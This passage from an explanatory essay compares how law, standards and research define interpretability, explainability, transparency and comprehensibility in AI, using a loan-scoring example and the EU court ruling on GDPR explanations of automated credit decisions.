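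In 2019, an Austrian court ruled against the company. The company had given CK a score and stated that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally, but the court found that this did not let her understand how the score came about. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the City of Vienna decided that the company had already done enough, although it had given her no further information.

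A second Austrian court appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give CK. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK had reason to want a check because the information she had received suggested very good credit, yet the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

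The Austrian court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires. Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court noted that different translations of "meaningful" suggest that the information should be useful, relevant, important or intelligible, and it treated these meanings as complementary. It concluded that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a result such as a credit profile.

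The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Its main purpose is to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The Court therefore held that neither sending someone a complex formula nor describing every step of the process would be sufficiently concise and intelligible. It also held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining.

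The Court suggested that a national court might accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation. The company would also have to explain any difference between the favourable result it gave CK and the assessment that led to the refusal. The right to check that one's data are correct comes from another part of the same Article.

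### Trade secrets and other people's data

Dun & Bradstreet had some reason to object, since a scoring company could lose business if competitors learned its method. The list of comparable scores would also have exposed information about other customers. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that the right to an explanation has to be balanced against such interests, but it did not accept that the company could do the balancing itself.

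A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, because the competing interests must be weighed in each case.

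Like an auditor with confidential access, the authority could check whether the lender's explanation matched its model even if the applicant never saw the formula. But it would need the skill and time to do so.

### What the ruling would require for the loan model

If the lender refuses the applicant automatically, its explanation has to name the facts that the model used and make their role intelligible. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press summary of the ruling, states that people must be able to understand both which of their data the company used and how. A letter could meet these conditions in four sentences:

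*We used your income, your debt ratio and your missed payments. With your debts and payment record, we would have needed an income of 82.5, and yours is 40. With your present income, we would have approved a debt ratio of 0.2 and no missed payments. Clearing the missed payment alone would not have changed the result.*

The four kinds of account do not do equally well:

| Account | Would it satisfy the ruling? |
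|---|---|
| Explainable: the letter | Probably, if it is true of the model that made the decision |
| Interpretable: the two formulas | Probably not by themselves |
| Transparent: the history of the weights | No, because it does not explain this result |
| Comprehensible: the required-income rule | Probably, if the lender shows how it applies to this applicant |

The required-income rule seems a better choice than the probability formula, even if a court would accept the formula, because it expresses the same decisions in ordinary arithmetic. The lender might object that its formula is not complex, so the Court's remark about complex formulas does not apply. That may be true for a statistician, but the formula contains an exponential, and an applicant who could not work out what −1.7 meant would be unable to contest it.

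A readable model makes compliance easier because the lender can derive the letter directly from the formula. With a neural network, the lender could find true counterfactuals by changing the file and rerunning it, but a few of these would reveal little about the general principles the network applied. A LIME explanation would describe more about nearby cases, but it might be wrong. The ruling requires an account of what the company *actually* did, but it doesn't specify how faithful a post hoc explanation must be to comply.

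Accurate statements can also fail to explain a decision. Income and the missed payment each lowered the score by 0.8 relative to the reference applicant's, so the lender could truthfully report that they had "equal weight". Much like CK, the applicant would then know a fact about the calculation but not understand the result.

The ruling would not reveal the 60 wrongly recorded defaults. The Austrian court had asked whether people should receive information on the origin of the parameters, but the Court of Justice did not include this in its answer. The applicant can check whether their own missed payment is real, but not whether other borrowers defaulted. An authority that examined the lender's records might find the errors, though the ruling does not require it to look for them.

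### Where official and research usage part ways

EU law and research agree most closely on explanation. Both the GDPR ruling and Article 86 start from a person affected by a decision, as explainable AI usually does. The ISO definition is also close, since it emphasizes important factors and the question "why". The four principles add faithfulness, which many definitions of explainable AI leave out.

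NIST's 2023 framework uses "explainability" for how a model works and "interpretability" for why it produced a result, which reverses the usual pairing. Bruckert and colleagues, for example, use "interpretable machine learning" for how a model works and "XAI" for why it produced a result. In Broniatowski's account, the intended audiences are reversed too, with engineers needing explanations and ordinary users needing interpretations. Researchers more often offer interpretable models to engineers and explanations to users.

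The AI Act is closer to NIST than to Rudin on this point. Article 13 concerns interpreting a system's *output* rather than reading its *model*, which is what Rudin's strict sense requires. A supplier could therefore satisfy the Article with a system that Rudin would not call interpretable.

For transparency, the mismatch is mainly in scope. Official texts use the word for notices, instructions, summaries of data and the wording of letters. The AI Act's closest match to the auditor's request is Article 10, on *data governance*, which covers the origin and preparation of training data and requires the data to be as free of errors as possible. An auditor who searched the Act only for "transparency" could miss this article, although it is the provision most likely to uncover the 60 errors. Article 10 is one of the high-risk rules, so it will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027.

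Of the four words, "comprehensible" has the smallest role in laws and standards. Article 13 of the EU AI Act uses it to describe instructions, and the GDPR uses "intelligible" in a similar way for letters to applicants. Neither law requires anything like Michie's ultra-strong criterion. A lender could probably comply without checking whether applicants understood its letter, although a court might take it into account if they clearly had not.

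## Why the terms are used interchangeably, and proposals to separate them

Lawmakers and standards bodies can fix what a word means within one document, but researchers have no such authority, and some prefer not to separate the terms at all. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues collected 606 papers from twelve computer-science conferences to see how researchers evaluate explanations. They treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, as they do "interpretable machine learning" and "explainable artificial intelligence", to avoid excluding relevant work because of its wording.

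It is hard to say how common interchangeable use is. Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, name six papers that equate "interpretable" and "explainable" and eight that separate them, and infer that separating them is more popular. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, state that most of the literature uses the two words interchangeably. Both could be right, because Graziani and colleagues looked at papers that propose definitions, and most papers just use the words. Even a single author can be hard to classify. Graziani and colleagues cite Lipton in their introduction as using the words interchangeably, and later as clearly distinguishing them.

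Reviews from 2026 still find no agreement on what the terms mean. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* (Ebraheem, Toghranegar and colleagues, 2026) reports no clear consensus on "explainable" or "interpretable". *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) reports that neither has a formal definition, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) finds that researchers use "transparency" just as inconsistently. In October, Zhong also described the terminology as inconsistent. These reviews mostly rely on earlier commentary and do not count how people use the words, so they are better evidence that specialists see a problem than of its size.

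### Conflicting definitions

Some of the definitions contradict each other. *Explainable AI* (Linardatos, Papastefanopoulos and Kotsiantis, 2020), a widely known survey of methods, draws a distinction that Ebraheem and colleagues summarise. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) proposes a different one for physicists. The table compares both with three definitions by authors cited earlier.

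| Source | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | The ability to explain something to a person or present it in understandable terms | No separate definition |
| Rudin | A restriction on the model's form that makes it useful to someone or consistent with knowledge of the subject | Usually a separate account of a black box, which may be unfaithful |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | A passive property: how far the model makes sense to a person | An active property: what the model does to clarify its working for an audience |
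| Linardatos and colleagues | The intuition behind the outputs: how easily people can see which inputs cause which outputs | The model's internal logic and mechanics |
| Gambhir and colleagues | The model's structure: whether people can understand or approximate its inner workings | The model's scientific content: whether people can connect those workings to existing knowledge |

Linardatos and colleagues associate explainability with a model's inner workings, while Gambhir and colleagues associate interpretability with them. Both groups hold that a model can be interpretable without being explainable, but they mean almost opposite things by it. Linardatos and colleagues also consider interpretability the broader term, whereas the specialists whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed tended to consider explainability broader, including those who said that the words were interchangeable.

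The physics definitions have the advantage of also applying to models that were not produced by machine learning. Astronomers describe the density of dark matter around galaxies with formulas whose parameters they understand well, but they cannot explain why the formulas have the shape they do. Gambhir and colleagues therefore call these models interpretable but not explainable. They think that a model cannot, in general, be explainable without being interpretable, because people have to identify some part or behaviour of a model before they can relate it to what they know. However, a task can require more of one property than the other. For example, physicists often train a network to imitate a slow simulation, and they can tolerate an opaque one if they understand the original simulation and know where the imitation fails.

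Their version of interpretability is also unusually broad. It covers whether people can access the model, whether its makers documented the training, and whether someone could retrain it. This overlaps with what Roscher and colleagues call transparency.

### One small tree, different verdicts

Suppose the lender trains a small decision tree on a data file that has no column names:

1. If V1 is 1 or more, refuse.
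2. Otherwise, if V2 is below 45, refuse.
3. Otherwise, approve.

The refused applicant has a V1 of 1 and a V2 of 40, so the tree's output is also a refusal. Anyone can follow the steps, but without the column names they cannot tell what the steps are about. None of the five sources discusses this tree, but their definitions seem to imply the following verdicts.

| Definition | Is the tree interpretable? | Is it explainable? |
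|---|---|---|
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | No, for anyone who does not know what V1 and V2 are | No separate test |
| Rudin | Only if its form is useful to somebody, since nobody can check it against knowledge of lending | The question hardly arises, because the tree needs no approximation |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Partly, since the steps make sense but the inputs do not | Not until something clarifies it for its audience |
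| Linardatos and colleagues | Doubtful, because it gives no intuition for why V1 matters | Yes, because its whole logic is visible |
| Gambhir and colleagues | Yes | No, because nobody can connect it to knowledge of lending |

The last two rows differ on both questions. Suppose we learn that column V1 is missed payments and column V2 is yearly income. The tree then becomes interpretable for Doshi-Velez and Kim and explainable for Gambhir and colleagues, although it still computes the same thing.

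Shallow trees are a standard example of a readable model, so it is easy to overlook how anonymous features can make them harder to interpret. Gambhir and colleagues include shallow trees among models that may be both interpretable and explainable, assuming that their parameters are meaningful. Rahman and colleagues warn that anonymous features can undermine this assumption. A tree with such features may no longer be decomposable, one of the three qualities that Lipton groups under transparency.

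### Why the words run together

The terms are used interchangeably partly because their ordinary meanings overlap. Doshi-Velez and Kim took their definition of "interpret" from the Merriam-Webster dictionary, which defines it using the word "explain". Graziani and colleagues trace both words to Latin and find that the verb behind "interpret" could also mean "explain". Rizzo and colleagues point out that "interpret" has a second sense, to understand something as having a particular meaning, so an author can switch senses without noticing. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), Sokol and Flach list 17 common terms in the field and find many definitions that use one to define another, such as "something is explainable when we can interpret it", which doesn't help a reader who knows neither word.

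The terms are also hard to distinguish because the same method often serves several of the aims they name. Graziani and colleagues classify families of methods by what each family helps to achieve. They credit simple local models such as LIME with explainability, transparency, intelligibility, accountability and auditability, so a lender using LIME could describe it with any of these five terms. They give a readable model all seven of the labels they consider.

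A third cause is that authors promise the same benefits whichever word they use. In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) describe a common argument in which a model lacks a capability such as explainability, an algorithm supplies it, and the capability then leads to a goal such as trust. They observe that "interpretable" or "explicable" could replace "explainable" without changing the argument. They also doubt the last step, since people may trust a system because of its record or its maker's reputation, and an explanation may fail to convince them.

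Debugging is another shared goal. Ebraheem and colleagues list it among the objectives of explainable AI, and Rahman and colleagues list it among the goals of interpretability. The review *Ethical, legal, and social issues of AI use in emergency healthcare* found that 29 of 33 papers on emergency medicine mentioned transparency, explainability, interpretability or explicability. The papers used these words without clearly distinguishing them, to express one ethical concern about practitioners and patients. Ethicists with that concern may have little reason to separate the terms as an engineer would.

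### Fields with different habits

Researchers also learn the terms from their own fields. Doran and colleagues searched papers from 2007–2016 conferences on cognitive science, computer vision, language processing and neural networks for words containing "explain", "interpret" or "compreh". (Their abstract mentions paper titles, but they describe using the conference proceedings.) The words were much more common in cognitive science than in the other three fields.

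The words surrounding these terms also differed by field. They often included words such as "participant", "task" and "effect" in cognitive science, "features" and "examples" in language processing, and "methods", "algorithms" and "results" at the neural-network conference. Doran and colleagues suggest that cognitive scientists use explanation terms more because they aim to explain the mind. A psychologist who "explains" an experimental result is not necessarily writing about explainable AI, which limits what the count can show. It does suggest that the fields began with different ideas of what needs explaining.

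"Transparent" also means different things in law and engineering. Graziani and colleagues compare an AI system to a car. An engineer who asks for transparency wants to see the pistons and how they drive the engine, while a legislator wants the driver to know how to start, steer and stop. A supplier could therefore truthfully call a system transparent and still satisfy only one of them.

### Search terms and funding

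Authors have a practical reason to use several labels, since readers may search for any of them. Nauta and colleagues list "explainable artificial intelligence", "interpretable machine learning", "explainability" and "interpretability" among their keywords. The survey by Linardatos and colleagues has "Explainable AI" in its title and "Machine Learning Interpretability Methods" in its subtitle. Literature reviews reinforce the habit. Rahman and colleagues searched for both "interpretable AI" and "explainable AI" and treated the results as one literature. This is sensible, because a search for only one term would miss relevant papers, but it also presents the two terms to readers as names for one subject.

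Funding programmes may have a similar effect. Sokol and Flach point out that DARPA's XAI programme sought both more explainable models and users' understanding and trust. Teams that built readable models and teams that explained black boxes could therefore both call their work XAI. The evidence for this cause is circumstantial, because it shows that broad labels are convenient but not that researchers choose them to attract readers or money.

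### Fixing the definitions

Graziani and colleagues tried to settle the terminology by agreement. They invited 18 experts to a public meeting in April 2021 and drew on eight fields, including law, sociology, health care and machine learning. Their definition comes from mathematical logic, where interpreting a theory means translating it into another one while keeping every theorem valid. They call an AI system interpretable if people can translate its working principles and outcomes into understandable language without affecting the system's validity.

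This works fairly well for the small tree, since translating "V1" as "missed payments" changes no decision. It is harder to apply to the loan formula. The required-income rule gives the same decisions as the formula but omits the probability of repayment, and it is unclear from the definition whether that omission is a loss of validity. For black boxes, Graziani and colleagues relax the requirement and accept approximations that preserve validity as much as possible. LIME could then qualify, but a lender could no longer use the definition to decide how much error is too much.

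The agreement is also looser than the word "global" suggests. Graziani and colleagues list separate definitions for particular fields alongside the general one. In EU law, interpretability means supplying meaningful information about a system's logic and consequences, and in sociology it must define a relationship of trust between people and machines. The terms are hard to apply consistently even within the paper. The text recommends local methods for achieving interpretability, but the classification does not list any local method as achieving it. They say they do not want to impose one taxonomy on everybody, and their work seems more useful as a dictionary for people from different fields than as a test of whether a model is interpretable.

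Sokol and Flach take a different approach and build their definitions around understanding. They sort the vocabulary into properties of a system, such as transparency, the roles that information can play, such as justification, and actions, such as reasoning. Explainability then combines several ingredients:

explainability = reasoning (transparency | background knowledge)

The vertical bar means "given". As in Sokol's later work with Vogt, a person or an algorithm reasons about transparent information, but here the reasoning also depends on what the person already knows, and it should lead to understanding. To understand a decision tree, a person must know how to read one and what its features mean. The tree with unnamed features is therefore transparent but not explainable to a loan officer until the clerk finds the column names.

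This definition gives a clear reason for the verdict and shows what would change it. It also suggests questioning the person afterwards as a test. The questions have to go beyond recall, because someone can memorise "V1 of 1 or more, refuse" without being able to handle a new problem.

Sokol and Flach's scheme has two drawbacks. First, it gives no single answer to whether a model is explainable, since the same decision tree can be explainable to the clerk and not to the applicant. That is probably correct, but it is inconvenient for a supplier that wants to label a product "explainable". Second, the scheme separates explainability from the other terms better than it separates those terms from each other. It puts transparency, interpretability, comprehensibility and six other terms in a single group of properties, so a reader who wants to know how interpretability differs from transparency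 needs another source.

### Interpretation as something done to an explanation

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that the confusion comes from mixing up explaining something with making it understandable. In one of several established accounts in the philosophy of science, an explanation is a valid argument from general laws and particular facts to the event being explained. The loan formula and the applicant's file together imply a score of −1.7 and a refusal, so on this account they explain the refusal whether or not the applicant can follow the argument.

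On this account, complexity does not make something less explainable. If the lender used a neural network with millions of weights, the list of calculations would be far longer, but it would still lead to the decision. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that a model can become more accurate without becoming less explainable. As models become more complex, however, people lose the ability to understand the explanation.

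*Interpretation* is then the process of turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. They classify interpretations in three ways:

- A *partial* interpretation explains the same thing in a new way, while a *total* one also changes the description of what it explains.
- A *local* interpretation covers only some of the cases that the original covers, while a *global* one is not restricted in this way.
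- An *approximative* interpretation roughly matches the original, while an *isomorphic* one has the same structure in more familiar terms.

Their example of a total interpretation resembles the unnamed tree. A medical network's output depends on a variable "v", which means nothing to the user. Someone finds that v stands for tissue that looks white on a scan, and replaces v with that description throughout the explanation. LIME would be a local, approximative interpretation of the lender's network.

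The proposal describes what many methods do, and it explains how a complete account can fail to help an applicant understand a decision. Its main drawback is that "explainable" no longer distinguishes between models. A lender that promised explainable AI in this sense could keep its promise with any neural network, as long as someone recorded the network's calculations. Under this proposal, the right to an explanation in the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling would be largely a right to an interpretation, since the Court held that a complex formula was not enough.

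Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that the goal should be understanding rather than explanation. In his view, a scientific explanation has to be true, and people do not have enough access to opaque models to give true explanations of particular decisions. They can still understand something through a simplified model that is partly false, as scientists often do. This gives approximations such as LIME a legitimate role, but there must be some limit on how false they can be, because an applicant who read the lender's letter about the missed payment would probably have felt that they understood the refusal.

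Rizzo and colleagues instead treat interpretation as part of an explanation, which consists of *evidence* from the model plus an interpretation that gives the evidence meaning. The weight of −0.8 would be evidence, and "a missed payment counts against you" would be its interpretation. For Erasmus and colleagues, by contrast, interpretation starts from an existing explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, follows a handbook that also treats interpretation as giving meaning to an explanation. Each version is coherent, but the meanings of the terms change from one to another.

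### Replacing the words with questions

A more radical option is to stop defining the words. Krishnan, as summarised by Erasmus and colleagues, argues that the search for definitions is misguided because it encourages people to treat every problem with opaque models as a lack of transparency, although other solutions may exist. The lender's 60 wrongly recorded defaults fit this argument, since comparing the records with bank statements would reveal them and a more readable model would not. Erasmus and colleagues accept that other solutions exist but reply that this is no reason to leave the words confused.

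Renftle and colleagues suggest describing algorithms by the questions they can answer. They imagine Alice, an ordinary user whose spam filter has marked an email as spam, and list seven questions she might ask, including why the filter classified this email as spam, how it distinguishes spam from other email, how it works, why it disagrees with her, and what spam really is. They then rule out questions that existing algorithms do not address, such as what spam really is, which is a question about the world rather than the model.

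Representing a model as a simple function of attributes that people understand involves two separate tasks. *Approximation* replaces a complex function with a simpler one. *Translation* replaces technical attributes, which exist only for the computer, with attributes that people can interpret and discuss. Translation may be trivial, as when a technical attribute records whether an email contains the word "money". It may also require research, or be impossible because no word exists for what the model has detected.

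This handles the unnamed tree better than any of the five definitions. The tree is already simple, so it doesn't need approximation, but it does need translation. An analyst would know immediately what to do next, whereas they could work that out from "interpretable but not explainable" only if they knew whose definitions were in use.

This approach also has problems. Renftle and colleagues conclude that current algorithms do not answer "Why is this email spam?", because they think a full answer includes how people created the model. Many researchers would say that LIME and counterfactuals do answer it. The disagreement shows that questions can be as ambiguous as labels. "Why did you refuse me?", for example, can have several meanings. Their claim that explanation algorithms ignore how a model came about is also too strong, since influence functions try to trace a model's behaviour back to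 training examples. A counterfactual such as "an income of 82.5 would have led to approval" does not fit their remaining question well, because it does not represent the model as a function.

A compromise is to keep the terms but attach a question to each, which does not require the whole field to agree first. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* does this for seven terms, giving each a core question, an example from pathology and a criterion for evaluating it. *Position* (2026), which calls for firmer foundations in the field, similarly avoids the need for prior agreement by recommending that anyone who proposes a method define the concrete problem it addresses, so that others can test whether it succeeds.

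### The case for loose usage

Some researchers see little need to separate the terms. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI): from inherent explainability to large language models* (2025) describes how authors distinguish the two words but says it will use them "loosely and interchangeably". It argues that people share a rough idea of what the words mean even without exact definitions, which is often true. A reader who sees "interpretable" in a survey's title can guess its subject, and a strict definition might exclude methods that the reader would want to know about.

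Settling the vocabulary too early is also risky. Gambhir and colleagues adopt definitions for their review but leave open whether these are good, because researchers' understanding is still changing. If the field had adopted Rudin's strict definition of interpretability, it would have needed another name for much of the work on the internal mechanisms of language models.

Using the terms interchangeably causes problems when someone makes a claim about a particular system. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, complains that the ambiguity lets some defenders of XAI remain "strategically flexible" when they face criticism. Similarly, if a lender complained that a supplier's explanation was unfaithful, the supplier could reply that it had promised only an understandable one. The critique provides working definitions for its own argument and does not try to settle the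 terms for everyone.

Using the terms interchangeably does less harm when the measurements are precise. Nauta and colleagues treat the terms as synonyms but divide the quality of an explanation into twelve properties, such as *correctness* (how faithful it is to the model) and *compactness* (its size). But few people who see a product labelled "explainable" would know which of these properties the supplier had tested. Nauta and colleagues found that a third of the papers that introduced a method supported it only with selected examples, and only a fifth tested it with users.
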